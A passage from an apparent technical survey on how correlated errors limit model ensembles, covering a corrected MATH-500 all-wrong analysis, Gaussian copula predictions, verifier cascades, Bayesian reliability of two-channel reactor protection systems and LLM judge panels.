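| Only C | 0% | 25% |
| A and B | 25% | 0% |
| A and C | 25% | 0% |
| B and C | 25% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

Suppose three models are each wrong on half the items, and any two are wrong together on 25%, as often as independent models would be. Phi, kappa and every other pairwise measure of correlation are then zero. But the rate at which all three are wrong together could be 0% or 25%, compared with 12.5% if the models were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this example to prove that no pairwise statistic can identify the all-wrong rate of three or more models. Pairwise data do set an upper bound, since the whole group can't fail together more often than any two of its models do.

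### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Many methods of combining models, including majority votes, routers and cascades, return one member's answer. A router picks a model for each question, while a cascade asks a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first seems unsure. When every member is wrong, all of these methods return a wrong answer, so their accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. They can therefore improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate.

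The ceiling does not apply to methods that produce an answer none of the models gave. If the true value is 100 and three models estimate 90, 95 and 115, all three are wrong but their average is right.

Chen set out to measure this ceiling for 67 models from 21 providers. The main test used 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. In June 2026 Chen reported that all 67 models had failed the same 17 questions, or 5.2%. In September Chen corrected the count to 0 of 330 on the project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), after an audit traced all 17 failures to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects, such as reference answers of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that the grading program could not match to any response, and the other was a truncated answer.

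The proof and the ceiling are unaffected because neither depends on the data. The June analysis is still useful as a case study because the excess of joint failures remained after several statistical checks, none of which could have revealed its cause.

### From pairwise correlation to an all-wrong rate

To see whether 17 joint failures were surprising, Chen needed a prediction based on the pairwise correlations. It came from a one-factor Gaussian copula, a model that Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, had also applied to language models. A copula links the separate error rates of several models into one joint distribution. If all the models have the same error rate e and all pairs are equally correlated, it works like this:

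1. Draw a hidden number U for each item from a standard normal distribution. A low U means that the item is hard for every model.
2. For each model, draw independent noise ξ from the same distribution and calculate Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ. Any two models' values of Z then have correlation r.
3. Count the model as wrong if Z is below the threshold t = Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives every model the right error rate.
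4. Choose r so that two models fall below the threshold together as often as the real models are wrong together. This r is the latent correlation, also called the tetrachoric correlation.
5. For a given U, each model is wrong with probability p(U) = Φ[(t − √r × U) / √(1 − r)], independently of the others. All k models are wrong with probability p(U)ᵏ, and the average of this over U is the all-wrong rate.

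In the earlier example, each model is wrong on 20% of items and both are wrong on 10%, so t is −0.84 and r is about 0.61. A model then has a 9% chance of failing an item of average difficulty (U = 0) and an 87% chance of failing a very hard one (U = −2).

Step 5 extends Eckhardt and Lee's argument from pairs to larger groups. With θ for the chance of failing a given item, the all-wrong rate of k models is the average of θᵏ. Pairwise data fix only the averages of θ and θ². The copula fills in the rest by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty, and other distributions fit the pairs equally well. All three columns below have 20% errors, 10% joint errors and a phi of 0.375 for every pair:

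| Number of models | Two levels of difficulty | Gaussian copula | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| 67 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 8.6% |

The first column is the earlier example of pure shared difficulty, in which 60% of items are easy and each model has an even chance of failing on the rest. In the last column, all models fail together on 8.6% of the items, and each errs independently on the rest at a rate of 12.5%. The three accounts predict the same results for pairs of models but very different results for a pool of 67.

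### Why phi exaggerated the gap

Step 4 requires the latent correlation, which is usually much higher than phi. Phi measures the association that remains after the hidden values are reduced to right and wrong. In the example, phi is 0.375 and the latent correlation is 0.61. Putting 0.375 into step 2 gives a statistical model in which pairs are wrong together on only 7.4% of items instead of 10%, so it doesn't fit even the pairs. For ten language models, it predicts an all-wrong rate of 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

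An early version of Chen's analysis made this mistake, and the paper keeps some of the results as a warning. With phi in place of the latent correlation, a pool of 15 models appeared to fail together 30 times as often as predicted on a mix of four benchmarks and 6 times as often on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. For the 67 models on MATH-500, phi averaged 0.53 and the latent correlation 0.78. The choice between them changed the apparent excess from 32 times to 2.5 times:

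| Model of the errors | Predicted all-wrong rate | June rate (5.2%) divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, using phi by mistake | 0.16% | 32 |
| One factor, latent correlation | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Separate latent correlation for every pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 1.96 |

For the third row, Chen dropped the assumption that all pairs are equally correlated, estimated a latent correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, and simulated 400,000 items. No joint normal distribution could have all the estimated correlations at once, so Chen used the nearest possible set. This lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the predicted rate somewhat too low.

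The Clayton copula addresses a different weakness. In a Gaussian copula, the link between two models fades at the extremes, so very low values of Z tend not to coincide. A Clayton copula keeps that link however low the values are. When fitted to the same average joint error rate, it still predicted only half of the reported 5.2%.

Chen also repeated the one-factor calculation for random subsets of the models. The ratio of reported to predicted all-wrong rates rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all 67. This is the pattern to expect from the last column of the earlier table, where every model gets certain items wrong however large the pool is. Chen concluded that the models had a shared blind spot that no pairwise model could represent.

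The conclusion was right that some questions had a shared cause of failure, but wrong about the cause, which was the grading. If no response can match the reference answer, every model is marked wrong, which is the pattern in that column.

### What 17 events could support

The original 5.2% had a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen calculated it with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which needs no approximation for small counts. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of 17 or more all-wrong questions in 330 would be 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of 17 or fewer would be 2.5%.

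The predicted rate of 2.1% implies about 7 all-wrong questions, and at that rate the chance of 17 or more is below one in a thousand. When Chen also allowed for uncertainty in the fitted correlation, the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted all-wrong questions was 1.7 to 3.4. Seventeen such questions were therefore enough to show that the one-factor model did not fit the recorded grades, but the size of the discrepancy remained uncertain.

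None of these intervals covers grading error. They show how much the results might vary with another sample of questions graded in the same way, and a bootstrap that resamples a misgraded question repeats the error. Ten reference answers that no response could match, 3% of the total, would have been enough to raise an expected count of 7 to 17.

That was a realistic number. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, cites estimates that 5–10% of the items in existing mathematics benchmarks have labelling or formatting errors, a rate that would be roughly 16 to 33 of Chen's 330 questions. In one of its examples, a stray comma separates ½ from √x in the reference answer, so a program that compares text rejects the correct ½√x. In other cases the key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* describes a problem in which Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and then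 buys 3 more. The question is how many he brought, and the key gives 9 instead of 6.

### Large pools concentrate grading errors

A large pool makes this problem much worse. As models are added, it becomes less likely that all of them miss a question with a correct answer key, but a faulty key can still cause every model to be marked wrong. Suppose that 1% of the questions have a key that no model can match, and that the Gaussian copula from the example describes the errors on the other 99%. Faulty keys then account for about 9% of the questions that two models both get wrong, 37% of those that ten models all get wrong, and 81% of those that 67 models all get wrong.

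*Physics* (2025), a collection of university-level problems, describes a check of the reference answers to problems on which two models had both been marked wrong. Where the two models agreed, reviewers independently worked out 157 of the answers. They suspected 8 errors in the key and confirmed 6. An earlier audit had probably removed other key errors, but most of the remaining cases were genuine joint errors, whereas none of the 17 cases in Chen's pool of 67 models was.

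Difficult benchmarks can have far more errors than the usual estimates suggest. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used AI to help review the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, then revised 135 and removed 12 (42% in total). In the Leipzig project itself, question authors corrected four answers during the later evaluation rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

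Chen's faulty grades also affected many more than the 17 questions. The best model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.6% in the June paper to 98.8% after the audit. That is a difference of about 50 questions, so at least 30 of the corrections were to questions that some other model had already passed. The June correlations of 0.53 and 0.78 come from the same faulty grades and are no longer good estimates for these models.

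Before publication, Chen replaced a grading program that had misread long-winded responses and put one model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points. For a test on competition programming, Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader, to exclude any that were impossible to pass. All 18 models tested still failed the same 5 of the 63 problems. But some of these problems allow several correct outputs, and a grader that checks only for the reference program's output rejects the others. With checkers that accept any valid output, at least one model passed each problem.

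Reading the questions that every model failed would have exposed the trouble quickly. There were 17 of them, against more than 22,000 graded answers.

### The all-wrong rate after the audit

| Test | First reported | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Science questions without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

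The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level exam. In June, the results seemed to show that removing the answer options makes all the models fail on some of the same questions, because at least one model had answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form. Most of the ten shared failures turned out to be on questions that could not be answered without the options. The new figure depends on how strict the grading is. Five language models judged the answers, and if all five must accept an answer for it to count as right, there are four questions out of 54 that no model answers correctly. The remaining MMLU-Pro question is doubtful too, since raters who did not know the models' results called it ambiguous.

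The true rate may be above zero even when the observed count is zero. The exact 95% interval extends to 1.1% for 0 of 330 and to 6.6% for 0 of 54. MATH-500 is also a weak test of whether models share blind spots, because a group cannot fail together more often than its best member fails. The best model is right on 98.8% of the questions, so the all-wrong rate could not have been above 1.2%, whatever the correlations were. Harder questions with carefully checked answer keys would be a better test.

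The corrected data also show that combining the models could add little on this test. A perfect selector would have scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the best model. Chen's 95% bound allows for a gain of up to 4.8 points, because the sample is small and the best of 67 scores tends to overstate that model's ability.

Real selectors gain much less than a perfect one would. At least one model in the pool of 15 was right on 96.7% of the mixed questions, while the best single model was right on 92.3%. A router trained to predict which model would succeed recovered 9% of that difference, with an interval that included zero. When GPT-5-mini was the router, it sent every question to the best overall model and gained nothing. The mix included MATH-500, so the June grading may have distorted the exact figures.

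### A floor for voting

Turkmen and colleagues used the same copula to answer a different question, namely how accurate a vote can become as the pool grows. They considered yes/no items and equally accurate models. With very many models, the share that is wrong on an item is practically p(U), so the majority fails when p(U) is above one half. That happens when U is below t/√r, which gives a lowest possible error rate of

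Φ(t / √r) = Φ[Φ⁻¹(e) / √r]

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule does better than voting in this setting if it sees only the answers and if "yes" and "no" are equally often correct. In the example with 20% errors and a latent correlation of 0.61, voting's error rate cannot fall below 14%. The all-wrong rate, which limits how well a selector can do, approaches zero under the same copula, so a selector that knew which model to trust could be right almost always, while voting could be right at most 86% of the time.

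They tested the copula with 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions converted to 8,366 yes/no items. The models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and their mean latent correlation was 0.55. Those averages give an error floor of 18.6%, and combining all 12 models gave an error rate of about 18.8%.

The agreement is partly luck. The best single model was wrong 17.1% of the time, and a group of five that Turkmen and colleagues selected for accuracy and complementary errors reached 16.3%. Both are below the supposed floor, which is possible because real models are not equally accurate or equally correlated. Latent correlations were around 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Combining all 12 models also required estimating the best response to each of 4,096 possible patterns of answers, many of them rare, which added errors unrelated to the floor.

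The more relevant test for the all-wrong rate compared how many models failed each item with the numbers the copula predicted. Fitting guarantees a good match for pairs but not for larger groups. The match was still close for larger groups, including on the rare items that nine or more models failed. Results were similar with 13 models on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

In June, Chen presented the MATH-500 results as evidence against this use of the copula. The audit removed that evidence, so the two studies no longer clearly conflict. But the copula's good fit for 12 or 13 models is only limited support for its predictions about 67 models. If every model failed together on an extra 0.5% of items, a chart of 12 models' errors would barely change, but the predicted all-wrong rate for a large pool could be several times too low.

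### Many checks in a row

The same difficulty arises when models check an answer one after another and the system returns it only if every check accepts it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets the chance of acceptance vary between wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks is then the average of the k-th power of that chance, just as the all-wrong rate is the average of θᵏ.

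In one of Han's calculations, half of the initial answers are wrong, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. Any two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, about 0.0006% of the answers that passed ten checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 1.8% would be wrong, assuming the chance of accepting a wrong answer follows a beta distribution.

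Further checks would keep lowering that figure, but only if every kind of error has some chance of being caught. If 5% of the wrong answers get past any check of this type, then at least 4.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks are added. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but Han shows that they provide little information about this limit, which depends on the errors that checks accept nearly every time. Even ten verdicts barely separate an error that always passes from one that passes 99% of the time, since the second will pass all ten nine times out of ten.

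## A two-channel safety system: updating a prior with joint outcomes

Nuclear reactors have protection systems that shut them down when conditions become dangerous. To guard against software faults, engineers sometimes build such a system from two channels that run differently written programs. Each occasion when the plant needs to be shut down is called a demand. Either channel can shut the plant down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A demand corresponds to a graded item, and the system's failure rate is the channels' joint error rate.

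*Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) shows how to estimate this rate for a particular pair of channels by combining a prior with observed outcomes. Estimation is difficult because good channels seldom fail, leaving few failures to count.

### Why separate test records are not enough

Suppose long experience has shown that channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B on 1 in 2,000. If the channels never fail together, the joint failure rate is zero. If A fails whenever B does, the joint rate reaches its maximum of 1 in 2,000. If the channels fail independently, it is 1 in 2 million, a thousandth of that maximum. Testing each channel separately for longer would make the estimates of the two individual rates more precise, but it would not narrow the range between zero and the maximum.

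Testing the complete system and recording only whether it fails avoids the problem. But it takes about three million demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues call this kind of testing the black-box approach. They asked whether an assessor could learn more from the same tests with what they call the clear-box approach, in which the assessor also records which channel failed.

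They chose Bayesian inference partly because classical confidence levels can give odd results here. If channel A passes 100 tests and the complete system passes 50 others, the classical method gives less confidence in the system than in channel A alone, although the system cannot be less reliable than either of its channels.

### A prior over four joint outcomes

The unknown quantities are the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the joint error rate j. The prior is a probability distribution over all three at once. Suppose that both channels then fail on r₁ demands, only the first on r₂, only the second on r₃ and neither on r₄. For given values of the three rates, the probability of these counts is proportional to

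j^r₁ × (e₁ − j)^r₂ × (e₂ − j)^r₃ × (1 − e₁ − e₂ + j)^r₄

An assessor gets the posterior, or updated distribution, by multiplying the prior by this expression and rescaling the result so that it sums to one. The assessor can also update the distribution after each demand, multiplying by the probability of the outcome that occurred and rescaling. The order of the outcomes does not affect the result as long as the channels and the source of the demands stay the same.

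The calculation is easiest with a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one. Four positive numbers define it here, which work like counts of imagined earlier items. To update the prior, we add 1 to one of these numbers after each real item.

Take two models and a prior worth 20 imagined items, in the same proportions as the earlier example of 1,000 items. The models then answer 100 real items:

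| | Both wrong | Only first wrong | Only second wrong | Neither wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Observed | 4 | 14 | 16 | 66 | 100 |
| Posterior | 6 | 16 | 18 | 80 | 120 |

The prior means give a phi of 0.375. The first few items can move this figure noticeably. If both models are wrong on the first item, the numbers become 3, 2, 2 and 14, and phi rises to 0.48. If only the first model is wrong, phi falls to 0.30. If neither is wrong, it rises slightly, to 0.38.

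After all 100 items, the posterior means are 5% for joint errors, 18.3% for the first model's error rate and 20% for the second's:

φ = (0.050 − 0.183 × 0.200) / √(0.183 × 0.817 × 0.200 × 0.800) ≈ 0.09

The 100 real items alone give a phi of about 0.03. The prior raises the estimate only slightly because it supplies a sixth of the total count.

### A posterior interval by simulation

The posterior also shows how uncertain phi still is. There is no simple formula for its distribution, but simulating it takes only a few lines of code:

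1. Draw four random numbers from gamma distributions with shape parameters 6, 16, 18 and 80.
2. Divide each by their sum. This gives one possible set of true shares for the four outcomes.
3. Calculate phi from these shares.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and take the interval from the percentiles, as in the bootstrap.

The interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.29, and about 81% of the draws are above zero. Before the 100 items, the same procedure gives an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The outcomes therefore rule out most of the high correlations that the prior allowed, but they don't settle whether the models' errors are correlated at all.

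Changing the prior's strength without changing its proportions shows how much the result depends on it:

| Prior | Imagined items | φ after 100 real items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 7 | 10 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.27 |
| 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 0.09 | −0.09 to 0.29 |
| 20, 20, 20, 140 | 200 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.39 |

Halving the prior's strength hardly changes the conclusion, but an assessor who made it ten times as strong would be confident that the errors are positively correlated, even though the real items show almost no correlation.

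That prior also fits the data poorly. If the true joint error rate were 10%, four or fewer joint errors in 100 items would occur only about 2% of the time. This conflict isn't visible in the last row, which has the narrowest interval of the three. Comparing the observed counts with the prior's predictions before the update would reveal it.

### Where convenient priors go wrong

The Dirichlet prior has a serious drawback for the safety problem. Littlewood and colleagues report that it produces the same posterior for the joint failure rate whether or not the assessor knows about the failures of single channels. In the example above, the estimated joint error rate is 6/120, or 5%. If both models had been right on all the other 96 items, instead of only one being right on 30 of them, the estimate would still be 5%.

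With a Dirichlet prior, the extra records therefore add nothing to an assessor's estimate of the system's failure rate. The prior is less of a problem for estimating phi, which also depends on the individual error rates. If neither model had made an error alone, phi would be 0.73 instead of 0.09.

Another shortcut is to treat the channels' own failure rates as known, which may seem reasonable for off-the-shelf products with long service records. Littlewood and colleagues tried this with rates of 1 in 1,000 for channel A and 1 in 2,000 for channel B. Their prior made every possible joint failure rate, from zero to 1 in 2,000, equally likely. The table gives the median estimate of the joint failure rate, per million demands, after 10,000 test demands:

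| Observed failures | Using joint failures only | Using all four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior) | 250 | 250 |
| A 10, B 5, none of them joint | 70 | 50 |
| A 10, B 5, one joint | 155 | 120 |
| A 10, B 5, five joint | 375 | 440 |
| None in either channel | 70 | 420 |

The middle rows show how using the full record, rather than the joint failures alone, can change the estimate. The estimate is lower when the channels fail separately and higher when every failure of B is also a failure of A.

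In the last row, 10,000 perfect demands raise the estimated failure rate from 250 to 420 per million, which seems absurd at first. This happens because the prior assumes that the channels' rates are fixed. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B on 1 in 2,000, the fewest demands have any failure when the channels' failures overlap completely. A run of 10,000 perfect demands is then about 150 times as likely with complete overlap as with none. Such a run is very improbable either way, and a sensible assessor would start to doubt the assumed rates, but this prior does not allow that. Littlewood and colleagues note that the estimated failure rate rises after any number of perfect demands, so the shortcut is useful only when the tests include some failures.

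The absence of joint failures in the second row is evidence against the strong overlap in their prior, but it cannot distinguish independence from negative correlation. With 10 and 5 failures in 10,000 demands, independence predicts 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005 joint failures. They take the result as a sign of negative correlation because they would expect about 2.5 joint failures even from independent channels. That figure comes from their prior, which on average makes half of B's failures coincide with A's.

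They also looked for a shortcut that would at least err on the side of caution. The assessor sets each channel's failure rate to the highest value considered possible and treats it as known. In all their typical cases, this gave more pessimistic results than a full prior, though they could not prove that it always would. But after 4,000 demands without a failure, the shortcut gave a median joint failure rate of 0.64%, compared with 0.23% before testing. Even the full prior gave 0.35%, because it assigned little probability to very reliable channels. They concluded that there was no easy way to avoid the difficulty of choosing a prior.

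Assuming that the channels fail independently is a worse mistake than any of these, because no evidence can correct it. Popov (2012), in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems…*, distinguishes this from the milder assumption that learning one channel's failure rate would not change the assessor's beliefs about the other's. The milder assumption leaves open how often the channels fail together, and observed failures can still override it.

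Choosing a prior is even harder for larger systems. Popov points out that four components have 16 joint outcomes, so a full prior has to cover 15 unknown probabilities and all the relations between them. The number of outcomes doubles with each added component, or with each model added to a panel.

### Asking only whether failures are worse than independent

Few assessors could state and defend a complete prior over three related failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore ask for just one probability, the assessor's doubt d that the channels are "not worse than independent". This is the probability that the joint failure rate is above p_A × p_B, where p_A and p_B are the channels' individual failure rates.

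They prefer this question to asking about independence. Safety engineers had told them, for instance, that they were 90% confident that two channels would fail independently. But exact independence is a single point on a continuous range, so giving it a 90% probability is hard to justify.

Many priors are consistent with a given doubt d, and the method uses one that gives the highest expected joint failure rate. Before any testing, this prior puts probability 1 − d on a joint failure rate of p_A × p_B and probability d on the failure rate of the better channel, which is the highest the joint rate can be. If each channel fails 1 time in 1,000 and the doubt is 10%, the expected joint failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the doubt.

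Now suppose that the system handles N demands without failing. The worst-case prior still has two points, but the upper one moves to a rate z. With c for p_A × p_B, the expected failure rate after the test is

[(1 − d) × c × (1 − c)^N + d × z × (1 − z)^N] / [(1 − d) × (1 − c)^N + d × (1 − z)^N]

and z takes whatever value makes this as large as possible. A very high z would do little harm because the test would probably have exposed it, while a very low z would add little to the failure rate.

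For 2,000 demands without a system failure, the worst z is 0.00054. The doubt falls from 10% to 3.65%, and the expected failure rate falls from about 100 to about 21 per million. No other prior with the same initial doubt gives a higher expected rate. This guarantee covers only the expected rate. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that the two-point distribution may be too optimistic in other respects, since it rules out any rate above z.

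The method grew out of discussions about licensing a real protection system with a target of one failure in a million demands. The engineers claimed rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the two channels and multiplied them. They argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for some dependence. But the product exactly equals the target, so in the formula any doubt pushes the expected rate above it.

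Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore worked through cases in which the product was one in ten million. With channels at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, meeting the target takes 43,667 demands without a system failure if the initial doubt is 10%, but 1,055 if it is 1%. With channels at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a doubt of 5% requires no testing, because the better channel is already close to the target, while a doubt of 10% requires 10,642 demands. For comparison, the plans for one British reactor design included about 50,000 test cases.

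The result now depends on the size of the doubt, and there is little evidence for any particular figure. In an earlier version of the paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo estimate it from the Knight–Leveson programs. They use the 162 pairs with one version from each university. For 139 of these, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that failures were no worse than independent. The test rejected it for the other 23, so their estimate of the doubt is 14%.

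That estimate is probably too low. Of the 162 pairs, 126 never failed together, so the test could not have rejected the hypothesis for them. Among the 36 pairs with at least one joint failure, it rejected the hypothesis for 23, or 64%. That rate would be too high for a pair about which nothing is known, but it shows that many of the 139 non-rejections reflect a lack of failures more than evidence of independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo also caution that the experiment was unlike a real safety project.

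All these calculations assume that demands are independent, which is wrong if, for example, one fault affects a series of similar demands. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use failure-free tests to derive conservative bounds that also account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

### Using a set of priors

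An assessor can also keep several plausible priors and report the range of results. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, do this for the share of failure events that involve more than one component. For a Dirichlet prior worth s imagined events, with an expected share t, the estimate after n multiple failures in N events is

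(n + s × t) / (N + s)

The assessor chooses a range for t and a range for s. Troffaes and colleagues make s easier to choose by relating it to hypothetical evidence. The upper limit of s is the number of consecutive single failures that would persuade the assessor to halve the highest plausible share of multiple failures. The lower limit of s is the number of consecutive multiple failures that would persuade the assessor to halve the lowest plausible share of single failures.

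Their example uses fictional but realistic numbers for two power lines that supply the same customers, who lose power only if both lines fail. National statistics suggest that 10–20% of failure events are double failures. The assessor lets s range from 1 to 4. Over 12 years there were 11 failure events, 3 of them double, which is 27%. The four extreme combinations give:

| | t = 10% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|
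| s = 1 | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| s = 4 | 22.7% | 25.3% |

The expected share of double failures is therefore between 22.7% and 26.7%. To turn this into a rate, Troffaes and colleagues combine it with a similar range for how often each line fails, based on 14 line failures in 24 line-years and a prior given the weight of three years of data. The customers can expect between 0.19 and 0.24 power cuts a year, or one every four to five years.

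The range is narrow because three double failures outweigh these weak priors. The prior matters far more when an event has never occurred. In another of their examples, a system of four components had 35 single failures, one double failure and no failures of three or four components. A prior worth ten events, based on an analyst's expectations, puts the share of events in which all four fail at 0.1%. A uniform prior puts it at 2.5%, about 23 times as high.

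Using a range for s, the prior's strength, also gives some warning when the prior and the data disagree. In the example of two models, varying s from 10 to 200 imagined items gives values of phi from 0.06 to 0.26. If the 100 real items had matched the prior's proportions, every value of s would have given a phi of 0.375. A wide range of phi indicates that the answer depends on how much weight the assessor gives to the prior. However, this range covers only the expected values, and each prior in the set still has its own posterior interval. Troffaes and colleagues left calculating these intervals for later work.

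### Why failure-free operation teaches little about correlation

In the power-line example, only failures can change the estimated share of failures that affect both lines. Years without a failure lower each line's estimated failure rate, but they give no evidence about whether the next failure will affect one line or both.

The Dirichlet example shows the same thing for error correlation. If we start again from the prior of 2, 2, 2 and 14, and both models answer the next 100 items correctly, the counts become 2, 2, 2 and 114. The estimated joint error rate falls from 10% to 1.7%, so the pair looks much more reliable. But the second model's estimated chance of being wrong when the first is wrong is still 2 out of 4, or 50%, with the same uncertainty as before. Phi rises from 0.375 to 0.48 because errors are now rarer overall while their overlap is the same.

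This is consistent with the result of Littlewood and Povyakalo, in which 2,000 demands without a system failure reduced the doubt from 10% to 3.65%. That reduction depends on the assessor treating the channels' failure rates as known and the test recording only whether the whole system failed. With rates of 1 in 1,000, each channel should have failed about twice in 2,000 demands, so the absence of a system failure suggests that when one channel failed, the other worked.

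If the assessor then learns that neither channel failed, this reasoning no longer works. With the same two possible joint rates, the doubt rises to about 25%, because perfect operation is more likely when failures overlap. This is the paradox from the earlier table. If the channels' rates are uncertain, as they usually are, the natural conclusion is that both channels are more reliable than expected, which leaves open how much their failures overlap.

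Evidence about correlation therefore accumulates only when a channel fails. If the second channel fails on about half of the first one's failures, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 failures of the first channel, or about 96,000 demands at one failure per 1,000. Systems in service could supply some of this evidence if operators recorded every time one channel failed and the other acted correctly. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no system in which this was routine. Such recording may be impossible in some shutdown systems, because the second channel may never have to respond once the first has acted.

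## Judge panels with few or no graded answers

Measuring error correlation directly takes hundreds of graded items, and many teams with judge panels have only a few dozen or none. They have to make up for the missing data with assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

### Estimating from a few dozen labels

Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, present BetaConform, a method for estimating how often a panel's majority is wrong. Each panel consists of up to eleven answers sampled from one model, so the correlation is between repeated answers, not between different models. If the answers were independent, the number of correct answers per item would follow a binomial distribution, and larger panels would make fewer errors. But in two test cases, the majority's error rate hardly changed as the panel grew, and most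 items had nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong.

The beta model from the section on nine judges, in which each item has its own chance of a correct answer, can describe this. S then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with an average accuracy of α/(α + β) and a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1) between any two answers. Qu and colleagues combine two such distributions, one for easy items and one for hard items, with w as the share of easy ones:

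S ~ w × BetaBin(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BetaBin(k, α₂, β₂)

The correlation formula applies only within one group, and the difference between the groups' average chances of a correct answer adds more correlation. Suppose half the items are easy (α = 9, β = 1) and half are hard (α = 3, β = 7). Within each group, the correlation is 1/11, or 0.09. Over all items, the chance of a correct answer has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.104, of which 0.090 comes from the difference between the groups. Dividing 0.104 by 0.6 × 0.4 gives a phi of 0.43.

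Under the published fitting procedure, almost all the correlation comes from that gap. The procedure sets α to the number of correct answers assigned to a group and β to the number of wrong ones. With 50 items, eleven answers each and two groups of equal size, α + β is 275 per group, so the fitted correlation within a group is below 0.01. Each added label would reduce it further, whatever the true correlation was.

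BetaConform measures how far each item's S lies from the average and tracks a high quantile of these distances. Labelling stops when a new item changes the quantile by no more than a set threshold. The paper gives this threshold as 0.03 in one place and 0.01 in another, but the label counts fit 0.03. A small change in the quantile from one item to the next does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

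When only ten labels are available, the method borrows from other datasets. It averages their fitted parameters with those of the new dataset, giving more weight to large datasets and to those with similar text. The table shows the average difference between the estimated and actual error rates, in percentage points, over eleven datasets:

| Model | Labels with stopping rule | Binomial | BetaConform | Ten labels only | Ten labels and borrowed prior |
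|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52 | 13.1 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| InternLM-2.5-20B | 53 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

BetaConform clearly beats the binomial, but Qu and colleagues compare it only with other fitted distributions. A simpler method is to count how often the majority is wrong on the labelled items. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 50 random items is off by about 4.5 percentage points on average, and an estimate from ten is off by about 10. Counting therefore looks at least as accurate as BetaConform's fitted mixture.

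The borrowed prior is also unreliable for individual datasets. It reduced Llama's error on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 15.3 points to 3.4, the result highlighted in the abstract. But it raised GPT-3.5's error on HalluDial, a set of dialogues, from 16.6 to 23.8. Two datasets can contain similar text while a model's errors are much more correlated on one of them.

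*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a labelled pilot to divide a fixed budget between generating answers and checking them. This is a less demanding use because it only requires ranking the possible divisions, so an error that shifts every prediction equally doesn't change the choice. The method fits beta distributions to task difficulty and to the judges' acceptance rates, and it fits a latent correlation for each pair of answering models. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight.

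Iyengar also derives when adding judges makes accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose that half of the answers are right, and one judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If a majority of several judges accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 67% to 63%. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Some of those answers may have been correct, since Chen found grading defects on the same benchmark.

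### Why votes alone cannot reveal shared mistakes

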